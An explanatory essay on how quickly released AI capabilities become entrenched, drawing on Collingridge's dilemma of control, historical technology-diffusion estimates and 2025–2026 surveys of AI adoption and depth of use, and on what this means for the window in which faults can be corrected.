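# How fast AI capabilities become entrenched after release, and what that leaves for safety

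## Why the time after release matters

An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as writing software or reading medical scans, regardless of which product offers it. It is released when people outside the developer can first use it. Users then find faults that the developer's tests missed, but at the same time they begin to arrange their work around the system, which makes any later correction more disruptive. Entrenchment is this second process, in which a released capability moves from first use towards a state that nobody can undo without more disruption than they would accept.

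Economists have measured diffusion, the spread of a technology among its possible users, for electricity and many other inventions. Their measurements are a rough guide to how long entrenchment takes, and so to how long a fault in a released AI system stays correctable. That time depends partly on who holds the model after release.

### What a release is

A model consists largely of its weights, a very long list of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question or an image, into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence prepared with the guidance of over 100 experts, places the ways of sharing a model on a scale, from models that outsiders cannot access at all to models whose weights, training data and code they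 can download and use as they like.

Most people use AI through hosted access. The developer keeps the weights, and users reach the model through an application such as a chatbot, or through a programming interface that lets other companies build products on it. Some developers also let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) without giving them the weights. Only the developer can change a hosted model for everyone at once or switch it off.

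Under limited access, the developer keeps the same controls but chooses the users. The American company Anthropic sells one model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields must apply for Mythos. Access was narrower in April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 150 organisations a preview of Mythos, as TechSpot reported in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026).

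Governments can also act through a developer's control over a hosted model. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. The order came three days after launch, according to Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both (Gangwar, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, 2026).

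Such an order would not work on a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The websites that distribute the files can take them down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but copies that people have stored or posted elsewhere remain. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Products built on the faulty version have the same fault, and malicious users can remove the model's safeguards.

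Open weights also have advantages. Many more outsiders can examine the model, which makes it more likely that somebody finds its flaws. Users who run a downloaded copy don't have to worry that the supplier will withdraw it. An open release tends to improve knowledge of a model's faults, but the developer gives up most of its power to act on that knowledge. Theft of a closed model's weights would have a similar effect without the developer's consent, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025.

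### Collingridge's dilemma

When the order came in June 2026, customers had had three days to build on Fable 5. If it had come three years after launch, Anthropic could have complied just as quickly, but its customers might have had much more to lose. People tend to become less willing to bear the consequences of withdrawing a technology as time passes, even if they still have the power to withdraw it.

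David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave this problem its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He began from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms: somebody must know that the harms exist or are coming, and somebody must still be able to change the technology. These conditions rarely hold at the same time. Change is easy early on, when too little is known about the harms to justify it. Later, Collingridge wrote, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

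His example was the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could have altered its design and use with little effort, but nobody could have foreseen smog or the effects of lead in petrol. By the time people understood those effects, the car was hard to change. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, traces the difficulty to growing interdependence, in which other technologies adapt to the first one and changing it means changing many of them too. Change also meets political resistance, because firms and users who profit from a technology will defend it.

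Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for AI, which they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed, but if they act early they may entrench measures that do not work. This second risk adds to Collingridge's argument, because a bad rule, like a technology, can become hard to remove.

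Collingridge's answer to the problem was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. He assumed that people will make mistakes about new technologies, and he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. A decision is highly corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can correct it quickly and cheaply. He called the cost of applying the remedy the control cost. Where nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he favoured options with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if the choice turns out badly. He also recommended keeping several technical options alive, and was wary of projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power and the US space shuttle.

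By these standards, a hosted model looks fairly corrigible in its first weeks, because one company can change it for everyone and most users still remember how they worked without it. An open-weight model does badly on the last part of the definition from the day it is released.

Collingridge accepted that corrigibility costs money, and Croy attacks the remedy on this point. A developer cannot spend its whole budget on detecting and repairing errors, so it has to decide how much corrigibility to buy. That depends on how frequent and severe the errors will be, which Collingridge said nobody can know early on. In 1908, nobody could have priced a programme to monitor air pollution from cars. Collingridge's partial answer was that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without predicting how it will interact with its surroundings. Croy finds this insufficient, and it is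 hard to disagree, because knowing that a system is flexible does not establish that the flexibility is worth its price.

Croy argues that prediction comes in degrees, so developers don't face a choice between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. For example, the consequences of an electric car were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the petrol car had been in 1908. With a little knowledge, a sensible developer makes sure that at least some of the options it pursues are correctable, and with more knowledge it can target its precautions better.

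AI developers seem to be in this middle ground. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards. Within three days of launch, the government had what Anthropic understood to be a new way around them. The company replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. The testers had learned a good deal before release, but Anthropic and the government still disagreed afterwards about how serious the problem was.

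A broader criticism is that the dilemma cannot hold strictly, because societies have brought harmful technologies under control many times. Parson reviews some forty years of such experience in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. Civil aviation has become very safe, partly because a limited number of competent organisations run it and build redundant protections into equipment, procedures and training. Even the car counts against Collingridge to some extent. Regulators eventually required cleaner vehicles, though only after letting millions of dirty ones onto the roads. They could do so because the pollutants were physical substances whose effects scientists could measure, however new the engine was.

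Parson answers much of his own criticism. Letting control lag and then catch up succeeds only if nothing collapses or becomes irreversible in the meantime. He also finds the tension between knowledge and control worst where a technology is diffuse and hard to define, and where its risks depend on how people choose to use it, and he lists artificial intelligence among such technologies. The remaining claim is weaker than Collingridge's but more useful. Control can catch up with a technology, and whether it does so in time depends on how long it lags and how quickly the technology becomes hard to change.

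Genus and Stirling report that Ron Johnston and others criticised Collingridge for treating technology and society as separate. Collingridge replied in 1985 that the story of a technology obviously includes its social and institutional side. For AI, this means looking for entrenchment in organisations as well as in software, since the software may stay easy to change long after the organisations around it have become hard to change.

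### From first use to irreversibility

Suppose a hospital tries out a scan-reading tool on a few dozen images a week. A survey of headline uptake, the share of people or firms reporting any use of AI, would count the hospital as a user. Two years later, the hospital uses the tool for the first reading of nearly every scan. The intensity of use has risen greatly, but headline uptake has not changed because the hospital was already counted.

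At this stage the hospital could still manage without the tool, because its radiologists read scans unaided not long ago. Taking the tool away would mean some months of overtime and slower reports, and these losses are the withdrawal cost. Suppose the hospital then stops replacing radiologists who retire, and new doctors train with the tool always switched on. After some years, nobody at the hospital can do the work at the required speed and standard without it. The hospital has lost its fallback, meaning the people, skills, tools or rival products that could take over, and heavy use has become dependence.

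Suppose somebody then discovers that the tool misses one kind of tumour. The hospital's dependence does little harm if the supplier can repair the tool overnight, but if the repair takes a year, the hospital must either keep using a tool it knows is faulty or send its patients elsewhere. If every other hospital in the region has made the same staffing decisions, the patients have nowhere else to go. Training new specialists takes years, and no health minister is likely to close the scanning departments in the meantime. For policy purposes, the situation is then irreversible, because even if it could be reversed, no decision-maker will accept what that would take.

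A technology may stop partway along this path. The hospital could have dropped the tool after the trial. It could also have used the tool on every scan but still required its doctors to read some scans unaided, so heavy use might not have led to dependence. Each step therefore needs its own evidence, and figures are much easier to collect for the first step than for the later ones.

ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare this with the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. People can open an account in a minute, but rebuilding a factory or a hospital department around a new technology takes longer. The early spread of AI is also uneven. Bengio and colleagues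 put the number of weekly users at 700 million or more, with over half the population using AI in some countries and probably under a tenth in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

AI will not necessarily take decades too. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the old gaps will hold, since software can reach users almost instantly through the cloud, and sufficiently capable AI systems might help speed up their own deployment. The comparison is also limited because the electrification figure measures productivity, and dependence can come sooner. A factory that has scrapped its steam engine needs electricity immediately, whether or not its output has risen.

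Some harms can occur before the later steps. A capability that helps people break into computer systems can do serious damage even if only a few people use it, long before any hospital or factory relies on it. Open weights make a release irreversible immediately, even if hardly anybody uses the model.

For a system that people come to rely on, the correction window is the time between release and the point where a fault can no longer be corrected without unacceptable expense or disruption. The faster people come to depend on the system, the shorter the window. If they can't notice a fault, agree that it is serious and repair it within that time, somebody has to find it before release, or users will have to live with it.

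## Adoption lags: how long until a technology is in use

The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention or release and its first real use in a given country, industry or firm. Economists have estimated it for technologies from spinning machines to mobile internet, and the estimated lag has fallen from decades to a few years. Generative AI (systems that produce text, images or computer code on request) seems to have cut it to days. Much of that fall is real, but some of it comes from changes in what people count as invention and as use.

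### Hybrid corn and the logistic curve

Economists usually trace the measurement of diffusion to a study of hybrid corn, which is grown from a controlled cross between inbred lines and yields about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn. American farmers adopted it in the 1930s and 1940s, but at very different times and speeds. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) set out to explain these differences.

In nearly every area, the share of land under hybrid corn followed an S-shape, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Griliches summarised each area's history with a logistic curve:

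P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here P is the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in year t, and e is about 2.718. K is the ceiling that P approaches in the long run, b sets the speed of adoption, and a places the curve in time. The midpoint, where P is half of K and growth is fastest, comes at t = −a/b. Growth at any moment equals bP(K − P)/K, so it is slow when few farmers have started and when little land is left to convert.

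Rearranging the equation gives ln(P/(K − P)) = a + bt, a straight line that is easy to fit to data. A speed of 1 means hybrid corn took four years to go from 12 to 88% of the acreage, and a speed of 0.5 means eight years. In Iowa, hybrid corn went from 6% of the acreage in 1935 to 90% in 1940. If the ceiling there was 100%, the speed was about 1 and the midpoint fell in late 1937.

Griliches fitted the curve to 31 states and 132 smaller districts, and dated the start of adoption in each area to the year it reached 10%. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. The South was later partly because good hybrids did not appear there until the mid-1940s. Hybrid corn was "an invention of a method of inventing", and breeders had to develop suitable strains separately for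 each locality. Seed companies went first to the areas with the largest markets.

Once hybrid corn seed was on sale, how fast farmers adopted it depended mostly on how much they stood to gain, which was more where yields were high and farms planted a lot of corn. Profit also explained much of the variation in the share of corn acreage eventually planted with hybrids. In the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, that share levelled off at 30 to 60% because hybrids were not profitable on the poorer land.

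The curve describes how adoption proceeds but doesn't explain why. Griliches later wrote that he had not been entirely happy with a formula in which time alone drives adoption, and in an appendix to his thesis he tried a version driven by profitability. The curve is also hard to fit to AI, because in its early years a logistic curve looks much the same whether its ceiling is 30% or 100%. Griliches estimated his ceilings by eye from nearly complete histories, and he warned that better hybrids would raise them. AI has no complete adoption history yet, and the product keeps improving.

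### Telling a late start from light use

Counting adopters largely hides the difference between a country with a thousand telephones and one with a million. Economists comparing countries therefore measure quantities, such as telephone lines or kilowatt-hours per person. These quantities have no obvious ceiling, and *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that they do not follow a logistic curve.

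Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn proposed another curve, which Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended. Leaving out the corrections for national income, it is:

y = β₁ + β₂t + β₃ ln(t − τ − D)

In this equation, y is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use in a country in year t, τ is the year of invention, and D is the adoption lag. If D is ten years longer, the curve moves ten years to the right and the country reaches every level of use ten years later. A lower β₁ moves the whole curve down, which means the country uses the technology less intensively, though it may have arrived just as early. The other two coefficients describe long-run growth and how sharply the curve bends at the start, and they are the same for all countries.

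A late start and light use both lower a country's total in any given year, and the method distinguishes them by how the curve bends. The last term adds growth in proportion to one divided by the number of years since adoption, so it adds four times as much in year 5 as in year 20. If growth in a country's telephone lines is slowing sharply, telephones probably arrived there recently. After several decades the curve is almost straight, and only its height still differs between countries.

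The lag is therefore inferred from the shape of the curve, not taken from records of when a technology was first used. The method fails if the data start too late to show the bend, and anything else that bends the curve in the same way, such as a subsidy that fades, could be mistaken for a lag. Comin and Mestieri concede that they cannot rule this out. They did test whether the same bend fits every country, and for 94% of the country-technology pairs they could not reject that it does.

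Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated an average adoption lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries. Comin and Mestieri put it at 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They also found that over two centuries poor countries' lags moved closer to those of rich countries, while the gap in intensity of use widened, so early adoption evidently does not guarantee intensive use, even much later. On average, non-Western countries used a technology about half as intensively as Western ones.

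Some studies report the usage lag, which is easy to confuse with the adoption lag. It is the number of years since the United States last used a technology as intensively as another country does now. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) gives the example of Uruguay, which in 1990 produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949. Its usage lag was 41 years, although electricity had reached Uruguay much earlier than that suggests.

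### The 2026 estimates

The most recent estimates come from *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), by economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. The paper applies Comin and Mestieri's method to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding mobile networks and clean energy to the older data. The average lag was 41 years. The table gives some of the results, with the number of countries whose estimates passed the paper's quality test.

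| Technology | Clock starts | Average lag (years) | Countries passing the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 | 29 of 68 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 73 of 118 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 60 of 121 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 35 of 62 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 63 of 64 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 21 of 26 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 43 of 45 |
| 2G mobile networks | 1991 | 8 | 23 of 110 |
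| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 | 43 of 87 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 32 of 54 |

Newer technologies show a strong trend toward shorter lags, but some recent inventions, such as solar power and electric cars, still have long ones. The kind of technology by itself accounts for about 58% of the variation in lags, and the country for about 28%.

Fink and colleagues dropped an estimate if it dated adoption more than ten years before the invention or was not statistically significant. Only 57% of the 2,233 country-technology pairs passed this quality test. For 2G, about a fifth passed, so the 2G average describes a small and possibly unusual group of countries.

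The figures for recent technologies are also hard to compare because they are measured from different starting points. The count begins with a laboratory cell for solar power, a General Motors prototype for electric cars, and commercial launch, after years of development, for the three mobile networks. The mobile data also count everyone living within range of a network, whether or not they use it. The two-year lag for 4G is therefore the time a finished product took to become available, while the telegraph's 51-year lag runs from invention to actual use.

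These three networks are also the only technologies in the data from after 1990, and each was an upgrade of the one before. They have a large effect on any forecast. Extending the trend for inventions before 1990 to a technology from 2022 gives a typical lag of about eleven years, while the trend for the three mobile networks gives about a year and a half. We can't tell from history which trend AI should follow, so it is better to look at AI directly.

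### Whether generative AI had a lag

According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), the telegraph and the car took four decades to reach countries around the world, while ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. ChatGPT spread faster because the internet was already in place. Fink and colleagues add that the United States accounted for over 70% of ChatGPT's traffic at launch but only about 25% a month later.

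The telegraph and ChatGPT figures are only loosely comparable. The telegraph figure is an average lag estimated from the quantity of use, while the ChatGPT figure is the time until somebody in each country opened a website, so one visitor per country is enough. The starting points also differ, since the ChatGPT measurement starts with a finished product.

The adoption lag for hybrid corn depends heavily on which event counts as the invention. The geneticist G.H. Shull proposed crossing inbred lines in 1908, Donald Jones made the seed practical to produce in 1918, and farmers could first buy the Iowa and Indiana experiment stations' hybrids in commercial quantities in 1933. Parts of Iowa reached 10% adoption in 1936, a lag of 28 years from Shull's proposal, 18 from Jones's work and 3 from commercial sale.

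Adoption of generative AI could be measured from the arrival of the method, reasonably dated to 2012, when the image-recognition system AlexNet set off the current wave of work on neural networks. It could also be measured from OpenAI's release of GPT-2, an early text-generating model, in 2019, or of ChatGPT in 2022. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, count from the first mass-market product, which they take to be ChatGPT for generative AI and the 1981 IBM PC for personal computers. In their February 2025 revision, they found that generative AI had spread about as fast as the PC at work, and faster than the PC or the internet once use at home was included. In the later published version, generative AI spread faster than the PC at work too. Anthropic (2025), in a report on the use of its own models, wrote that AI had reached in two years the adoption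 rates that took the internet around five.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) measures the spread of generative AI from GPT-2 and the spread of the PC from the first personal computers of 1977. By the second quarter of 2026, 45% of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs. That was seven years after GPT-2 and three and a half years after ChatGPT. The internet took about seven years to reach a similar level, and the PC took sixteen. Measured from GPT-2, AI's spread at work has been fast but not unprecedented.

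The product clock is better for measuring the correction window, because faults in a system can only harm its users once it has some. The method clock is useful because it also counts the time available for safety work before a product launch. Between 2019 and 2022, for example, researchers could study models like GPT-2 while hardly anyone depended on them. A short lag after a product launch may follow a long period in which people could have learned about the technology, if they had known what to look for.

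### Upgrades through existing products

The launch of ChatGPT was also unusual because it had to attract users, while later models went to people who already used the chatbot. When a developer replaces the model behind a chatbot, everyone who opens it the next morning has the new model, without having to install anything or even know about the change.

In their earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008) treat a technology as a series of versions, or vintages, and define the adoption lag by the age of the best vintage in use. Somebody has to pay a fixed cost to bring each vintage into a country, and nobody does so until the expected profit covers it. In the model's steady state, the lag is proportional to ln(1 + b), where b is the barriers to adoption (unrelated to Griliches's b), so the lag is zero when there are no barriers. A new tractor has to be built, shipped and bought, but the developer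 of a hosted AI model bears nearly all of the cost of switching to a new version, so b is close to zero for the user.

A new capability that arrives through an upgrade can therefore skip the slow beginning of the S-curve. On a curve as steep as Iowa's, adoption takes about two and a half years to go from 1 to 12%, and during that time a fault affects few people, most of them enthusiasts. ChatGPT, however, already had over 300 million weekly users by December 2024, according to Bick and colleagues, so any fault in a new model would have reached every user of the affected feature.

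Some people receive upgrades without having chosen an AI product. Bick and colleagues found that 14% of working-age Americans used AI built into other products, such as Microsoft Copilot, in late 2024. When the supplier changes the model inside an office program, the employer may not decide again whether to use it.

An upgrade makes a capability available to everyone at once, but people still have to discover it and find a use for it. A chatbot's new ability to analyse spreadsheets changes nothing for somebody who only asks it for recipes. Companies that build products on a model through a programming interface, and users of open weights, can often stay on an older version for a while. A developer can send out a fix the same way as an upgrade, but somebody has to find the fault first, and an upgrade has no early adopters to find it before everyone else is exposed.

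### The dispute over speed

If first use is now almost immediate, the remaining disagreement is about what happens next. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing methods, developing applications and adopting those applications, and they expect each to have its own speed limit. Methods can therefore advance very fast without making the other two fast.

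Safety is one of the limits they identify. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most of these systems used statistical techniques that were decades old, because complex models are hard to test in every situation where they will be used. For example, a hospital tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been relying on diagnoses doctors had already made.

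WIPO's evidence from other fields supports the idea that rules can determine how quickly a technology comes into use. Genetically modified crops take an average of 16.5 years to get from discovery to regulatory approval. Governments can also change how quickly adoption happens. Genetically modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80% of cotton land in the United States but five in South Africa, partly because South Africa had streamlined its approvals. A safety rule limits adoption less if a country can relax it to keep up with a rival.

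Approval rules also control official uses better than private ones. A hospital may need years to approve a diagnostic system, while a doctor can ask a chatbot a question immediately. Bick and colleagues suggest that low prices and products aimed at consumers may explain why individuals have adopted generative AI faster than firms. Employees had earlier brought online file storage into their companies in much the same way, without waiting for the IT department.

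The other limit Narayanan and Kapoor describe is organisational. Electricity was slow to raise productivity because factory owners gained little from motors until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and retrained their workers. For AI, they write, "adoption is about software use, not availability". They also doubt comparisons with the PC, because PCs were expensive in the 1980s and buyers may have used them for many more hours than people now spend with chatbots.

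Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports them on this point. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found gradual and uneven uptake, held back by training needs and company policies. In South Korea, where adoption is roughly twice the American rate, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that AI saved its users 3.8% of their working time. They mostly used that time to lighten their workload rather than to produce more, and their employers had not reorganised around the technology.

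Payroll data also count against a sudden transformation. In Esposito and Zhang's economic model, a large gain in AI efficiency that reached all firms at once would cut paid hours by 4.6%. The same gain spread over seven years would cut them by about 0.25% at the lowest point. American payrolls showed no large drop up to early 2026. This rules out the sudden case but doesn't confirm the gradual one, because, as Esposito and Zhang point out, the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls.

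The opposing view rests partly on existing infrastructure, since AI can use the internet, phones and computers that people already have, whereas electricity needed power stations and cables. This is plainly right about first use, at least in richer countries. In 2023, only 12% of Africans had access to a 5G mobile network, compared with 74% of Europeans. The argument is less convincing about deeper use, because the factories in Narayanan and Kapoor's example had electricity but lacked a layout that made good use of it. Similarly, an internet connection does not give an insurance company a way of organizing its work that makes good use of AI.

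A bolder argument is that AI will itself remove the organisational limits on its adoption. According to Sarma and colleagues, the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner holds that highly capable systems could adapt to each workplace, learn on the job and solve the problems that hold up their own deployment. Firms that waited would then lose out to competitors. A steam engine could not redesign a factory for electric motors, but a capable AI system might be able to plan its own introduction. If so, the record from 1835 to 2009 is a poor guide to how quickly AI will be adopted.

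Esposito and Zhang report two series from the US Census Bureau. The share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in October 2025. Under a broader question about any business function, it rose from 17% in November 2025 to 24% in October 2026. If adoption eventually reaches all firms, both series imply a logistic speed of about 0.5, half that of hybrid corn in Iowa. On this measure, firms did not adopt AI any faster over these three years, even though the models improved greatly. This result is tentative, because if adoption levels off at 50% of firms, the speed rises from about 0.55 in the first series to 0.64 in the second, and neither series measures how much a firm uses AI.

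New firms offer a way round the organisational limit because they have no old routines to change. Two studies that Esposito and Zhang review found that generative AI raised the formation of new firms by 10 to 20% in the industries where it is most useful. In the computer era, this route was important but slow. By 1998, American firms founded in 1978 or later employed 42% of workers on payrolls. AI-era firms have not yet shown up in payroll data.

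The evidence from individual tasks is also mixed. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. Today's tools are far more capable, so the slowdown itself is out of date. The misjudgement may matter more for diffusion, because it suggests that people can adopt a tool quickly and enthusiastically before it helps them.

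Existing infrastructure has so far removed most of the delay before first use, but organisations still set the pace of adoption after that. Nobody has seen a system speed up its own adoption across a whole economy. Sarma and colleagues doubt that current data can show whether one will, because the claim is about systems much more capable than those the data cover. Safety planners who rely on slow organisations to keep the correction window open are therefore relying on a limit that has held up to 2026 but that AI developers are working to remove.

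## Depth of use against headline uptake

Surveys of headline uptake give the same weight to an accountant who asks a chatbot one question a month and a programmer who works with it all day. Intensity of use, measured in hours, tasks or output, shows the difference. It is also a better guide to how disruptive a correction would be, because the accountant can easily go without one answer a month.

*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026, but that they spent only 5.2% of all working hours using it. Even that share overstates reliance on AI, because people still do much of the work themselves while they use it.

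### Measuring reliance

One way to estimate reliance is to multiply three shares:

R = u × h × m

Here u is the share of workers who use AI for their jobs, and h is the share of those workers' hours that they spend using it. The last factor, m, is the share of this AI-assisted work that AI mainly does, with a person only giving instructions and checking the result. R is the share of all working time that goes into tasks AI mainly does. R can't be higher than u, so a survey that reports only u gives an upper limit on R.

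In the United States, u was 43% in January and February 2026. The 5.2% of hours covers all workers, including those who never use AI, so it already equals u × h. Dividing it by 43% gives an h of about 12%, or nearly five hours in a 40-hour week, assuming users and non-users work equally long hours.

Nobody seems to have measured m for a whole economy. The best available evidence comes from a US government survey of businesses, which Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyse in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Of the firms using AI, 66% used it solely to augment tasks, meaning that it helped with work people still did. Among firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had done so for only a small number of tasks. At most about a tenth of AI-using firms, then, had handed over more than a few tasks (29% of the remaining 34%). This is a share of firms and not of tasks, so it can't go straight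 into the formula, but it suggests that m is low. With an assumed m of 25%, which is probably generous:

R = 0.43 × 0.12 × 0.25 ≈ 0.013

On this estimate, AI does most of the work in about 1.3% of American working time, roughly a thirtieth of the headline figure. R falls to 0.5% if m is 10% and rises to 2.6% if m is 50%. Even if AI did most of the work on every task people used it for, R would be only 5.2%.

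The hours are rough estimates because respondents chose from ranges of daily use. Bick and colleagues counted "more than 4 hours" as exactly four, so a programmer who uses AI throughout an eight-hour day counts as using it for half the day.

Time spent using AI also differs from the amount of work AI does. American workers' estimates imply that AI saved 2.3% of total working hours. If the reported hours cover the whole of each task, work that now takes 5.2 hours in every 100 would have taken about 7.5 hours without AI. The difference could become much larger with AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Someone who spends five minutes handing an agent a day's work will report five minutes of use. As people delegate more, hours of use could fall while reliance rises, so surveys will also need to measure how much finished work comes from AI.

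### What the main surveys found

The US Census Bureau runs the largest regular survey of firms. It covers about 1.2 million businesses, split into six groups that each answer once every 12 weeks. A representative of each firm reports whether it used AI in the past two weeks. The Bureau began asking more detailed questions in November 2025, and about 117,000 businesses replied, a response rate of around 10%, according to Bonney and colleagues.

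Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or accounting. Weighting firms by the number of people they employ raises this to 32%, because large firms are more likely to use AI. Among adopters, 57% used it in three or fewer of the 15 functions on the questionnaire. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52% of adopters), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%).

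Firms' use has grown since then. In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% of firms used AI, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the Census results. The question changed in October 2026, when an executive order led the Bureau to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, wondered whether this would affect the answers. The new wording doesn't seem to have made much difference, since the last reading before it was 24.6% and the first after it was 24.2%.

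Bick and colleagues surveyed workers instead of firms, with about 3,000 respondents in each of seven countries in their 2026 round. They recruited people through an online panel and weighted the answers to match each country's workforce. They gave a short definition of generative AI that named products such as ChatGPT, then asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In the six European countries, 32% of workers said yes, compared with 43% in the United States. The European shares ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in the United Kingdom.

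The gap between American and European workers was wider in hours of use than in uptake. European uptake was about three quarters of the American rate, but Americans spent about twice the share of their working hours using AI as workers in the United Kingdom, Sweden and the Netherlands, and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy. Differences in employer encouragement, workforces and firms statistically account for nearly all of the gap in uptake. This doesn't prove that encouragement causes use, but if it does, European uptake could rise quickly once more managers encourage AI use.

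The polling company Gallup counts anyone who uses AI at work at least a few times a year as a user. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 53% of American employees met that definition in August 2026, but only 32% used AI at least a few times a week and 16% used it daily. A year earlier, the figures were 45%, 23% and 10%, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. The share of employees counted as users grew by less than a fifth over the year, while the share using AI daily grew by about 60%. Headline uptake therefore makes people seem more reliant on AI than they are, and its slower growth hid how quickly that reliance was increasing during this year.

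Hours of use have not risen as steadily. The best regular measure is Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which uses an American survey by some of the same economists as *Mind the Gap*. Nordqvist's *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (2026) reported that in May 2026, 45.2% of workers used generative AI for their jobs and it took up 6.3% of total working hours. By August the tracker showed 40.5% of workers and 5.3% of hours. Other polls found no such fall. Gallup's total rose slightly between the second and third quarters. In polling by the research group Epoch AI and the company Ipsos, the share of American adults using AI at least six days a week for any purpose rose from 8% in March to 19% in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*. The tracker's fall may be sampling error, or occasional users may have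 stopped while regular users did more, and one quarter's data isn't enough to determine which.

### Why the surveys disagree

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares four estimates of American AI adoption in late 2025, which range from 18% to 78%. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI, and the survey behind the Harvard tracker found that 41% of workers used generative AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of business executives implied that 54% of workers worked for employers that used large language models, and 78% for employers that used any kind of AI.

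These figures could all be roughly right, because they measure different things. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. If only those large firms adopted AI, about 1% of firms would use it, but more than half of all workers would have an employer that did. Many of those workers might never use it themselves.

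The period a survey covers also affects how much use it records. A business that uses AI only for its quarterly accounts could truthfully tell the Census Bureau in most two-week periods that it had not used AI. Gallup would count an employee who uses AI once a quarter as a user all year.

The wording of survey questions also affects measured uptake. Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, points out that the Census figure jumped from 10% to 17.3% when the Bureau broadened its question from production to any business function. European statisticians ask about eight specific technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation, which may remind people of uses they would otherwise forget. In early 2025, 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used at least one of these technologies, but only 4% used AI in production. Bick and colleagues estimate that a survey like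 the European one would have found 34% of American firms using AI, about double the Census figure.

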